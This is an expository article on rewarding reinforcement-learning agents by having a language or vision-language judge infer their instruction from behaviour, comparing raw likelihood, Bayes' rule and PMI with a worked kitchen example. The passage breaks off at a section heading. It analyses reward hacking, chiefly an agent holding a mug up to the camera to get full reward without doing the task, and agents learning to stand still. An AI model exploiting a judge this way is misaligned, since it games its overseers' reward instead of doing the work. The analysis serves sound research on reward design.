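# Inferring an agent's instruction from its behaviour, judged against alternative instructions

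## Scoring an agent by guessing what it was told to do

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. When people give the agent an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the red mug in the sink", something has to turn that instruction into a reward. One approach is to show a record of the agent's behaviour to a language model, or to a vision-language model (which also takes images or video), and to reward the agent according to how well its behaviour reveals the instruction. The idea is that if an observer who never heard the instruction can work it out by watching, the agent probably followed it. This inference can fail because some instructions are so common that they look probable after almost any behaviour, and because an agent can make its goal obvious without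 achieving it.

The instruction, written i, is the sentence that tells the agent what to do. The trajectory, written τ (the Greek letter tau), is the record of what the agent observed and did in one attempt. The judge is the model that reads the trajectory and scores it. The policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives a probability to each available action in each situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less than earlier ones. When a judge supplies the reward, the agent makes many attempts, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent, whether or not the score measures what the designers wanted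 it to measure.

The alternative, writing the reward by hand, quickly gets difficult. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, give the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". A hand-written reward has to recognise an L in any position and orientation, wherever the irrelevant blue blocks lie. For unrestricted language, it would have to cover everything people might say. So they trained a reward model on examples of instructions paired with finished states, using the states the agent reached as examples of failure. Because this labels a good agent's successes as failures, they discarded the supposed failures that the reward model scored highest, and discarding the top 75% worked best. In a grid world with 990 possible instructions about where to put blocks, the resulting agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, against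 99.9% for the best agent trained on a programmed reward.

General-purpose models can now fill every role in this loop. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games from the screen. One Gemini model proposes a task, the agent attempts it, and another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. In ASKA, a game that the team had kept out of the earlier training, the agent at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks and eventually passed all of them. The judge that supplied the training scores also measured this improvement, so the result shows mainly that the agent learned to get high scores from that judge. When people instructed a self-improved agent by hand, it got much further through the game than the original had and built a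 shelter within an hour, which is better evidence that it improved.

### Four questions for a judge

The score depends on what the researchers ask the judge. Four questions are common, and they sound more alike than they are.

**Did the agent complete the task?** The judge sees the instruction and the trajectory, but no alternative instructions. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) shows a model a robot video with the statement that the video completes a certain task, and bases the reward on the probability of the answer "True". To tell successes from failures, it combines this with a direct yes-or-no question about the whole video. On 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, the better of its two models scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure about 96% of the time.

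Judges of task completion still make errors in both directions. *VLAW* (2026) found that a plain yes-or-no answer was too generous, and counted a trajectory as a success only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. In *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a vision-language model decided whether to keep each retrained version of a robot's policy. It kept 3 of 15 candidates, and a separate judge outside the loop rejected none of them. But it also discarded 2 improvements that the outside judge had certified, mostly because the statistical test ran out of trials. A yes-or-no verdict also gives the agent little to learn from until it first succeeds, and *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes a shift in recent work towards models that predict progress as well as success.

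**How probable is the text of this instruction?** Now the judge sees the trajectory and assigns a probability to the words of the instruction, as if it were about to write them. This probability, p(i|τ), is the raw instruction likelihood. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018) used it in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* to train an agent that follows directions through a building. They argued that rewarding success alone ignores the route, so an agent that wanders into the right room at random gets the full reward, while one that follows every direction but stops a little short gets none. They trained a second model on human demonstrations to reconstruct the directions from the path, and added the probability of the true directions, adjusted for their length, to the ordinary reward for getting closer to the target.

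Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues (2023), in *FoMo rewards*, applied the same idea to a pretrained language model. They froze the language model and an image model, trained a small network to connect them, and prompted the language model to infer an instruction from the trajectory. The likelihood appealed to them because it can change at every step, whereas a success signal may arrive only at the end. They compared scores on correct and deliberately altered trajectories but did not train an agent on them. Chen and colleagues also tried asking for the instruction and found it less effective than asking about completion.

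A judge can be shown an agent's trajectory and a list of instructions, and asked to assign each instruction a probability of being the one the agent received. Planning research has long studied a version of this problem, called goal recognition. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem by the rules of the domain, the starting state, a finite set of candidate goals, and an ordered sequence of observed actions, possibly with gaps. The answer is a probability distribution over the candidate goals. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) rewards the agent when the probability assigned to its true goal passes a threshold. In *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026), a work on simulated students, the judge must identify which student profile the researchers assigned, and the trajectory must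 also show each of the profile's characteristic behaviours and pass a set of mechanical checks.

**What instruction would you write for this behaviour?** The judge writes its own guess, without seeing the original instruction or a list of options. In *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch (2024) tested this on recordings of people's actions on a phone or website, and found that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were worse than people at describing what the person was trying to do. Turning the written guess into a reward requires comparing it with the original instruction. An, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Cycle-Consistent Search* for an agent that searches for information. A model reconstructs the question from the search record, and the reward is the similarity between the reconstructed question and the original. *Iron* (2026) similarly compares the instruction with the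 inferred intent at each step, for agents that operate software.

The written instruction can also be used for training. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model describe what a trajectory actually achieved, then trains the agent as though that description had been its instruction. A failed attempt at one task can therefore become a sound example of another.

Only the completion question is directly about whether the task got done. The other three are about identifying the instruction, and they treat completion as the reason it is easy to identify. They differ in the alternatives to the true instruction, which are the other entries if the judge is given a list and otherwise every other sentence the judge could have produced.

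### Probabilities, logarithms and Bayes' rule

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The expression p(i|τ) means the probability of instruction i given the observed trajectory τ. A language model produces text one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product shrinks quickly as the sentence gets longer. For example, ten tokens at 0.5 each give about 0.001.

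For this reason researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability is zero for an event that is certain and negative for any other, so an event with a log-probability of −2 is more probable than one with −5. In one check, Chen and colleagues paired the same successful videos with the right instruction and with instructions from other tasks. The log-probability of "True" averaged −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with the others, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006. Subtracting log-probabilities is equivalent to dividing the probabilities, so the difference of 3.36 means that "True" was about 29 times as probable with the right instruction.

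Bayes' rule says how to get from "how often does this instruction lead to this behaviour?" to "how likely is this instruction, now that I have seen the behaviour?":

p(i|τ) = p(τ|i) × p(i) / p(τ)

p(i) is the instruction prior, the probability of the instruction before anyone sees a trajectory. p(τ) is the overall probability of the trajectory, the sum of p(τ|i) × p(i) over all possible instructions. Suppose a household robot is told "open the window" 80% of the time and "water the plant" 20% of the time, and that it picks up a jug in 10% of attempts at the window and 60% of attempts at the plant. If someone sees it pick up a jug, the products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the window and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the plant. Dividing each by their sum, 0.20, gives a probability of 0.4 for "open the window", down from 0.8, and 0.6 for "water the plant", up from 0.2.

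A language model that reports probabilities does not necessarily follow this rule. Gusmão and colleagues showed models either about a tenth of an agent's actions or all of them, and counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place. GPT-4o was correct 44% of the time with a tenth of the actions and 45% with all of them. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model at the time, improved from 47% to 79%. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's lack of improvement to some models staying anchored to what they already expect of a domain, however much evidence they receive.

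The softmax turns any list of scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In their reward, Baumli and colleagues use the similarities between an image and each goal description as scores, after dividing them by a number called the temperature. A lower temperature gives more of the probability to the highest-scoring description. If the score of each instruction i is log p(τ|i) + log p(i), the softmax reproduces Bayes' rule exactly. The probabilities always sum to one, so when the list is short, at least one candidate gets a sizeable probability even if none of them fits.

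### A kitchen with two mugs

A small example makes it possible to compare scores by hand. All of its numbers are invented. An agent works in a kitchen with a counter, a sink, a red mug and a blue mug, and it receives one of three instructions:

- A, "go to the counter", with prior probability 0.5
- B, "put the red mug in the sink", with prior probability 0.25
- C, "put the blue mug in the sink", with prior probability 0.25

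Its attempts take one of five forms, labelled R, U, M, S and X. The table gives the probability of each trajectory under each instruction, p(τ|i). The last column gives the overall probability p(τ), which weights the instructions by their priors.

| Trajectory | Under A | Under B | Under C | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R: red mug into the sink | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.1800 |
| U: blue mug into the sink | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.1875 |
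| M: both mugs into the sink | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1000 |
| S: walk to the counter and stand there | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5250 |
| X: hold the red mug up to the camera over the sink and never let go | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.0075 |

Each column sums to one because the agent always does one of the five things, but the rows do not. Row S has an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.525, so the agent ends up standing at the counter in more than half of all attempts. Usually the instruction asked for this, but sometimes the agent set out to move a mug and got no further than the counter.

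R completes instruction B, and U completes instruction C. M completes both, so a judge that checks completion should accept it for either instruction, while a judge that has to pick between the two can only guess. X completes neither because the mug never reaches the sink, but only an agent given B ever does X.

Suppose also that the judge knows the priors and the table exactly. No real judge does, but the assumption means that any problem with a score in the kitchen example comes from the score itself, not from the judge's errors about the priors or the table. The table describes the agent before any training on that score. Training then changes the numbers. X occurs in only 3% of attempts under B, but that is often enough for reinforcement learning to find it and make it more frequent if the score favours it.

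## What the raw probability of an instruction rewards

If a judge applied Bayes' rule exactly, the raw instruction likelihood, p(i|τ), would favour behaviour that fits the given instruction better than the alternatives, rather than behaviour that fits any instruction at all. In the kitchen example, an agent told to put the red mug in the sink (B) does so (trajectory R) with probability 0.60. Multiplying this by B's prior of 0.25 gives 0.15, and dividing by the overall probability of R, 0.18, gives p(B|R) = 0.83. The table below gives the result of the same calculation for every trajectory and instruction. Each row sums to one, apart from rounding.

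| Trajectory | p(A\|τ) | p(B\|τ) | p(C\|τ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R: red mug into the sink | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| U: blue mug into the sink | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| M: both mugs into the sink | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| S: walk to the counter and stand there | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| X: hold up the red mug and never let go | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

An agent given B scores 0.83 for doing what it was told and 0.10 for standing at the counter. It scores 1.00 for doing X, which doesn't complete the task, because only an agent given B ever does X. This is a serious fault, but it comes from rewarding distinctive behaviour rather than generic behaviour.

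Bayes' rule, slightly rearranged, shows why standing at the counter does so badly:

p(i|τ) = p(i) × [p(τ|i) / p(τ)]

The fraction compares how often the behaviour occurs under this instruction with how often it occurs overall. A generic trajectory is behaviour that would be about as likely under many instructions. If it is exactly as likely under all of them, the fraction is one and the score equals the prior, which is 0.25 for B. Standing at the counter scores below 0.25 for B, because an agent given A does it far more often. An agent can score above the prior only by doing something more common under its own instruction than overall.

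So if a real judge rewards generic behaviour, the cause must be a difference between that judge and this ideal one, or how training uses the scores. There are four main possibilities.

### Common instructions have a head start

The formula multiplies the evidence by the prior, so a common instruction starts with a higher score. If the camera fails and the judge sees only a black screen, A still gets 0.5 and B gets 0.25. A rule that counted every score above 0.4 as a success would count the black screen as a success for A.

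A strong prior can also outweigh strong evidence. Suppose a rare instruction has a prior of 0.001, and the agent does something 100 times as likely under that instruction as under the others. The probability of the instruction rises only to about 0.09. Now suppose an agent with a common instruction (prior 0.5) does something half as likely under its instruction as under the others. The probability falls only to about 0.33. The second agent gets more than three times the reward of the first, even though its behaviour is evidence against its instruction.

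Researchers who match captions to pictures encountered this problem early. *Deep Captioning with Multimodal Recurrent Neural Networks (m-RNN)* (2014) describes a model that looks for the right caption by calculating each caption's probability given the picture. Captions made of very frequent words can score highly for any picture, so the model divides each caption's probability by its average over many pictures. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of people posing in a kitchen. The false caption "people are cooking in a kitchen" has an advantage because it is a slightly more common sentence than the true one.

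In the same work, Lin and colleagues tested BLIP, a model that can write captions for images. When BLIP had to choose a caption for a given picture from a large collection called COCO, the raw text probability ranked a correct caption first 19.7% of the time. A separate part of BLIP, trained to judge whether a text and a picture match, did so 71.9% of the time. But when BLIP had to choose a picture for a given caption, the two methods were about equal, at 55.6% and 54.8%. Lin and colleagues suggest that language biases matter less in this direction. A caption has the same prior whichever picture it is compared with, so the prior cannot change which picture ranks first.

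Reinforcement learning usually resembles choosing the picture, because the agent has one instruction and its trajectories compete for reward. The prior probability that an exact judge gives the instruction therefore multiplies all their scores by the same factor. This may be part of why the raw likelihood was useful to Wang and colleagues. In one of their experiments, the agent tried several paths for each set of directions in unfamiliar buildings and learned to imitate the path that made the directions most probable. The gap in success rate between familiar and unfamiliar buildings fell from 30.7% to 11.7%.

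The head start does cause trouble when the training compares scores across instructions, for instance by keeping the highest-scoring attempts from a mixed batch. It also causes trouble when the judge adjusts too little to the agent's behaviour, as GPT-4o did in the goal-recognition tests by Gusmão and colleagues. With such a judge, an agent with a common instruction gets a high reward for almost anything, and an agent with a rare one gets little even for a perfect attempt, so neither can learn much from its reward.

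### The probability of a sentence is not the probability of a task

The calculations so far treat p(i|τ) as a probability over tasks, but a language model gives a probability over sentences, which it computes word by word from the video and the preceding words. The words "red mug" and "sink" become much more probable when a red mug and a sink are in view, whatever the agent does with them.

Suppose the judge gives the words "red mug" a probability of 0.02 when no mug is visible and 0.4 when one is. Suppose it also gives "put" and "in" a combined probability of 0.3 if the mug stays where it was and 0.6 if it ends up in the sink. Then pointing the camera at the mug multiplies the score by 20, while moving the mug into the sink only doubles it.

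An instruction's raw probability also depends on its wording. "Put the red mug in the sink" and "place the red cup in the basin" can describe the same task, but they split its probability, and the more common wording gets the larger share. Averaging the log-probability over the words keeps long instructions from scoring lower merely for their length, but a predictable sentence still has an advantage over an unusual one.

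Lin and colleagues measured how often a model can pick a picture's true caption from several options using only how predictable the wording is. They gave the model, BLIP, random noise instead of the picture. In one test, the false captions are made by shuffling the words of the true one. BLIP chose correctly 99.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%, and the real picture raised this only to 99.5%. In a harder test called SugarCrepe, the false captions are realistic sentences, and BLIP got between 71% and 77% right from noise, where guessing would give 50%. A judge can therefore give the true instruction a much higher probability than the alternatives without using the trajectory.

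In 2023 Lubana and colleagues tested whether the likelihood of an instruction responds to the right things in a video. Their judge used a small network to connect an image model with 300 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a language model with one billion, which is very small by current standards. The videos came from VIMABench, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects on a table. Its instructions mix words and pictures, so the researchers replaced the pictures with descriptions such as "blue-green polka-dotted flower", which was practical for 7 of the 13 tasks. They trained the connecting network on about 270,000 recordings of a controller that had full information about the scene, and tested it on another 30,000.

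The researchers tried three kinds of training. Maximum-likelihood training raises the probability of the instruction after a successful video. Contrastive training also lowers that probability after a bad video, which they made by reversing the successful one or repeating a single frame for the same length of time. Success-detection training raises the probability of the instruction after the successful video and also teaches the model, when asked whether a video solves the task, to answer "True" for the successful one and "False" for the bad one.

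The table gives the average log-probability of the true instruction for three of the tasks. In the sorting task, the arm puts all the objects that match a container into that container. In the there-and-back task, it moves an object into one container, then into another, then back to where it started.

| Task | Training | Correct video | Reversed | One frame repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
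| Sorting | Maximum likelihood | −0.80 | −1.18 | −1.14 |
| Sorting | Contrastive | −1.52 | −77.28 | −44.30 |
| Sorting | Success detection | −1.25 | −2.97 | −2.28 |
| There and back | Maximum likelihood | −6.22 | −6.33 | −7.53 |
| There and back | Contrastive | −9.71 | −9.83 | −10.08 |
| There and back | Success detection | −9.84 | −9.97 | −10.04 |
| Rotating | Maximum likelihood | −4.10 | −4.08 | −4.12 |
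| Rotating | Contrastive | −4.65 | −4.61 | −4.68 |
| Rotating | Success detection | −4.92 | −4.86 | −4.88 |

After maximum-likelihood training, the sorting instruction was only about 1.4 times as probable after the correct video as after a frozen frame. An unrelated recording lowered the average to −37.49, so the judge did use the video. It had learned which scenes went with which instructions, but its output barely depended on whether the arm had done anything. Lubana and colleagues call this a shortcut. Longer tasks take more steps, so a recording's length helps identify its task, and a reversed or frozen video keeps both the length and the objects.

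Contrastive training fixed this on five of the seven tasks. On each of those five, the instruction became more than a thousand times as probable after the correct video as after either altered one. Success-detection training also helped on those five, but it made the instruction only about 2 to 44 times as probable after the correct video as after the frozen one. The there-and-back task improved very little under either method. Rotation did not improve at all, and the reversed video scored slightly higher than the correct one after all three kinds of training. A frozen frame did about as well as the full video, so whatever the judge used to recognise a rotation instruction was already present in a single frame from before anything turned.

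It is hard to know how much the contrastive result would help a learning agent. The bad videos in the test were altered in the same two ways as those in training, so the judge may have learned mainly to spot reversed and frozen videos. An agent fails in other ways, for example by carrying an object only most of the way or putting it beside the container. Lubana and colleagues did not train an agent, so their experiment could not show how the judge would score such failures or whether an agent would learn to exploit the judge.

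They also kept the correct video and changed the instruction. In the task of putting one object into a container, naming other objects lowered the average from −4.50 to −17.48 after maximum-likelihood training. This drop doesn't necessarily show that the judge noticed which objects the arm had handled. The change replaced the shape but kept the old colour and pattern, so a "blue-yellow striped frame" became a "blue-yellow striped bowl". If the scene contained no such bowl, the judge could have rejected the instruction without watching the arm.

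Chen and colleagues met a related problem in 2026 while developing TOPReward. In an appendix, they describe an alternative to their completion question. They showed the model a robot video, introduced the instruction as the task that the video completes, and added up the log-probabilities of all the instruction's words. This worked less well than the completion question. They hypothesize that the model gives a high probability to any object in the instruction that appears in the video. If the task is to peel an apple, for example, the word "apple" would get a high probability as soon as the video shows an apple, even if nobody has peeled it yet.

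The completion question avoids this because the prompt already contains the whole instruction. Only the probability of "True" counts, and the presence of an apple is a poor reason to answer "True". This explanation is plausible, but the appendix doesn't test it and gives no figures for the comparison. A test could compare videos in which the apple is visible but untouched with videos in which it never appears.

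Asking whether the task was completed does not make the judge reliable, either. *RoboReward* (2026) gives an example from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data. The task was to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel. The model gave the attempt 5 out of 5, although the last frame showed the monkey in the air above the towel. The model was asked the right question but misread the image, so a different formula would not have helped.

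### A judge may check only whether the behaviour is compatible

A literal listener accepts any behaviour that makes the instruction true. For "put the red mug in the sink", it gives R and M the full score and S and X zero. It judges completion better on S and X than the exact posterior, which gives X the highest score.

The raw probability of an instruction does not distinguish R from M. An agent that sweeps both mugs into the sink gets a full score for both the red-mug instruction and the blue-mug instruction, so it can use one routine for both and never learn which mug is which. The exact posterior gives M less than half of R's score, because M is equally likely under the two mug instructions. Whether M deserves a lower score depends on what the person wanted. M completes the task, and someone who only needs the red mug out of the way may not care about the blue one, but someone who was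 about to drink from the blue mug will.

Real judges often check even less than this. Some rewards measure how similar a model's numerical summary of the instruction is to its summary of the video. Lubana and colleagues point out that such summaries can reflect which things are present but lose how they are related, so "do A, then B" gets a summary very close to that of "do B, then A". *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports tests of this kind of reward in the game Crafter, among other settings. Scores stayed high even when the researchers altered the pairs of trajectories and instructions so that they no longer matched.

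To see how these errors affect learning, the researchers then replaced the judge with simulated rewards containing known errors. Rewarding the agent for steps it had not completed slowed its learning considerably, and it did worse than an agent that received no reward for following instructions. One simulated reward ignored the order of the steps and rewarded later ones before earlier ones were done. The agent trained with it got stuck repeating actions that achieved nothing. A program generated the errors in this experiment, and a real judge's errors would be less regular, but the results suggest that a reward that is too easy to earn can be worse than no reward.

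### Scoring the behaviour instead of the instruction

The last possibility is that the score uses p(τ|i), the probability of the behaviour given the instruction, instead of p(i|τ). For B in the kitchen example, R then scores 0.60, S 0.20 and M 0.15.

Standing at the counter now scores higher than putting both mugs in the sink, even though the second completes the task, because p(τ|i) is not divided by p(τ). Standing at the counter is a common way to fail at B, and the score doesn't account for how common it is under every other instruction too. R still scores highest, so an agent that can manage R has no reason to stand still. The danger is greater early in training, when an agent that always knocks in the blue mug along with the red one would score higher by standing still.

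In *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict the next frame in videos of experts, then rewarded an agent at each step with the log-probability of the frame that followed. Across 28 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robot arms, agents trained this way often came close to the expert and sometimes beat agents trained on the real task reward. But on the robot-arm tasks, the model at first gave high probabilities to videos in which nothing moved, and the agents learned to stay almost still. The researchers suspect this happened because the arm moved so little between frames, especially at the start of a demonstration, that "no change" was usually a good prediction. Using only every fourth frame helped.

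The most probable behaviour can also be unlike normal behaviour. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 flips, the single most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, yet a typical sequence has about 600. An agent that only maximises probability seeks the equivalent of 1,000 heads. The researchers therefore added a reward for exploring, and without it the agents' behaviour collapsed. Unfamiliar details also caused problems. In Pong, the expert never conceded a point, so the model gave a low probability to any scoreboard showing a point for the opponent, and the agent tended to behave erratically once it had conceded one. Covering the scoreboard made the agent more stable.

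The best-known example of generic output comes from chatbots. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, studied models that choose the most probable reply to a message. For the question "How old are you?", a model trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles gave "I don't know" an average log-probability of −0.79, against −1.64 for "Twenty-five". It also ranked "I don't know" first when asked for its name. The researchers partly attribute this to frequency, since about 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitles contain "I don't know", while any specific answer is rare. Zheng and Li (2026), in *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models*, still list generic replies among the weaknesses of standard text generation.

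In this comparison the message corresponds to the instruction and the reply to the trajectory, so a chatbot that maximises p(reply|message) is like an agent that maximises p(τ|i). Its "I don't know" corresponds to the agent standing at the counter. A judge that guesses the instruction from the trajectory uses the reverse probability, p(i|τ), which for a chatbot is p(message|reply). *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) points out that "I don't know" scores badly on this reverse probability, because it can answer almost any question and so gives little clue to which one someone asked. The dull replies are therefore evidence against p(τ|i), and it would be a mistake to cite them as evidence that p(i|τ) rewards generic behaviour.

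Li and colleagues used the reverse probability as a remedy. They trained a second model to predict the message from the reply, had the original model generate a long list of candidate replies, and reranked them using both probabilities. On Twitter conversations, BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human replies, rose from 4.31 to 5.22. The number of distinct two-word sequences divided by the total number of words generated rose from 0.107 to 0.270. The test replies had been selected partly for being interesting, which favours any method that avoids dull ones, but the increase in variety does not depend on that selection.

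Li and colleagues also tried penalising each reply according to how probable it was without any message. This needs no second model trained in reverse, and it also improved both measures, though by less. But fluent sentences are more probable than garbled ones, so the penalty fell on good grammar as well as dullness, and the model began to choose ungrammatical replies. They dealt with this by applying the penalty only to the first few words.

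## Dividing by how probable the instruction was beforehand

A common instruction already has a high probability before anyone sees the trajectory, so one remedy is to score only the change. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the trajectory raised the probability of the instruction:

PMI = log p(i|τ) − log p(i)

PMI is positive if the trajectory made the instruction more probable, zero if it made no difference, and negative if it made the instruction less probable. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the probability by e. The simplest way to estimate the prior p(i) is to ask the judge for the probability of the instruction without showing it a trajectory.

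Bayes' rule gives PMI a second form. Dividing both sides of p(i|τ) = p(i) × p(τ|i) / p(τ) by p(i) and taking logarithms gives

log p(i|τ) − log p(i) = log p(τ|i) − log p(τ)

The trajectory therefore raises the probability of the instruction by the same factor as the instruction raises the probability of the trajectory. For an agent in the kitchen that received B and put the red mug in the sink (R), the left side is log(0.83/0.25) and the right side is log(0.60/0.18), and both are 1.20 nats.

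### Why a real judge can give two different answers

The kitchen judge calculates all four probabilities from a single table, so the two sides always match. A language model has no such table, so researchers calculate the four probabilities separately, and the two sides may not match. For the left side, they add up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the instruction's words, with and without the trajectory in view. For the right side, they score the trajectory with and without the instruction.

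*CONTESTS* (2024), a paper on testing language models for this kind of consistency, gives a toy example with a two-word sentence in which each word is "yes" or "no". Suppose a model estimates that the second word is "yes" with probability 0.9 and that, if it is, the first word is also "yes" with probability 0.9. The probability of "yes yes" is then 0.81. Suppose the model also estimates that the first word is "yes" with probability 0.1 and that, if it is, the second is also "yes" with probability 0.1. The probability of "yes yes" is then 0.01. PMI calculated from these numbers is 2.2 nats in one direction and −2.2 in the other.

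Trained models are usually less extreme. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025), Luo, Xu and colleagues proved that an exact model would give a text the same probability whatever order it predicted the words in. They then trained 27 small GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, with the text in forward, backward or scrambled order. The forward and backward models' results on 9,413 passages correlated above 0.99, but the forward models consistently gave the text a slightly higher probability, and the gap grew with model size. The scrambled models did much worse. The experiment only suggests that some mismatch is normal, because it compared separately trained models, while a judge is one model answering two kinds of question.

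*LEDOM* (Yin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that produces text from the last word to the first, and used it to estimate the probability of a question given an answer. Combining this with an ordinary model's probability of the answer given the question improved the choice among candidate answers, with gains of up to 15% on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition. Even if both probabilities were exact, the reverse score would differ from the forward one by the prior probability of the answer. Removing that prior may help by itself, so the gain doesn't prove that the two directions conflict.

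### With one instruction, the prior cancels

Suppose an agent has one instruction, i, and produces two trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂. The difference between their PMI scores is

[log p(i|τ₁) − log p(i)] − [log p(i|τ₂) − log p(i)] = log p(i|τ₁) − log p(i|τ₂)

Subtracting the prior cannot change which trajectory ranks best, because the prior is the same number in both brackets and cancels. For B, the kitchen trajectories rank X, R, M, S, U with or without the correction. An agent that holds up the red mug and never lets go (X) still gets the highest score.

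An exact judge's raw instruction likelihood already accounts for how common the behaviour is, so there is little left to correct. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) includes a scoring rule of this type, which rates each answer by the probability of the question given that answer and ignores the answer's prior. Because the question is the same for every answer, this rule ranks the answers exactly as PMI would.

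Lin and colleagues tested the effect of dividing by a caption's prior probability, using the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 on two tests, Winoground and EqBen. Each item has two pictures and two captions, and the model earns a point only if it matches both correctly. When the model chose captions for given pictures, dividing by each caption's prior raised the score from 36.3 to 44.3 on Winoground and from 25.7 to 42.9 on EqBen. When it chose pictures for given captions, the scores stayed at 37.0 and 42.1. An agent trying to follow one instruction is similarly choosing behaviour for a fixed instruction, so dividing by that instruction's prior would not change its choice.

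Taking the logarithm, unlike subtracting the prior, can change what an agent learns. Suppose an agent given B cannot tell the mugs apart. It can move one at random, which produces R or U (the blue mug) equally often, or it can move both (M). The average raw likelihood is 0.43 for moving one at random and 0.38 for moving both, so the raw score favours moving one. The average PMI is −0.52 for moving one and 0.41 for moving both, because the logarithm gives the wrong mug a very low score. The average of log p(i|τ) favours moving both by exactly the same margin. An experiment that finds PMI better than p(i|τ) therefore also needs an agent trained on log p(i|τ) to show whether subtracting the prior contributed to the improvement.

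The cancellation also happens in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method in which a model makes several attempts at the same prompt. *Range-GRPO* (2026) describes GRPO as subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. A variant, Dr. GRPO, skips the division. Suppose an agent given B makes four attempts, R, M, S and S, where S is standing at the counter. Their log-likelihoods are −0.18, −0.98, −2.35 and −2.35, with an average of −1.47. Switching to PMI raises every score, and therefore the average, by 1.39, so R is still 1.28 above average and the agent learns the same thing.

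*Shop-R1* (2025) proves that GRPO's adjusted rewards stay the same when all the rewards are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. In its example, one success and three failures earn rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 or 1, −1, −1, −1. Under both schemes, GRPO adjusts the success to about 1.73 and each failure to about −0.6. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that the result for multiplication does not hold when designers add several rewards together, because rescaling just one of them can change which attempt scores higher. Subtracting log p(i) only shifts the reward by a constant, so it still cancels in such a sum, and in Dr. GRPO.

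The prior does not cancel if it depends on the opening scene and the attempts start in different scenes. *Shop-R1* notes that in ordinary reinforcement learning, adding a constant to the reward can give an agent a reason to prolong or shorten its attempts. Log p(i|τ) is never above zero, so an agent that receives it as a reward at every step may do best by stopping early. PMI can be positive at every step, and the agent then gains by prolonging the attempt.

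### What PMI does in RMiPO

A similar cancellation occurs in methods that train a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The best-known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO's formula for the reward contains a term that depends only on the prompt (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025, *InfoPO*). Computing this term would require summing over every possible response, but the term cancels when DPO subtracts one response's reward from the other's.

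Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, apply PMI to such pairs. Their method, RMiPO, takes a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a less preferred response y_l. For each response it calculates log p(y|x) − log p(y), which lowers the score of responses that are common whatever the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two PMI scores reduces to

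log p(x|y_w) − log p(x|y_l)

The prompt's prior, p(x), cancels out. If the prompt is an instruction and the responses are trajectories, this leaves the difference between the trajectories' log raw instruction likelihoods. RMiPO benefits from PMI because it starts from the probability of the response, which favours common responses. A judge that starts from p(i|τ) gets no such benefit. RMiPO never calculates p(x|y) directly, so the equality holds in practice only as far as the model's probabilities are consistent.

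Liao and colleagues use the PMI difference to set a margin, between 0.3 and 1.6, by which the preferred response should outscore the other. The margin is smaller for pairs that PMI already separates well. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMiPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 49.1% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, against 44.7% for SimPO, an earlier method with a fixed margin. Removing the mutual-information component lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 69.1 to 67.6. This effect is modest, and it is only indirect evidence about PMI as a reward, because RMiPO uses PMI to set the margin instead.

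### Where the prior does matter

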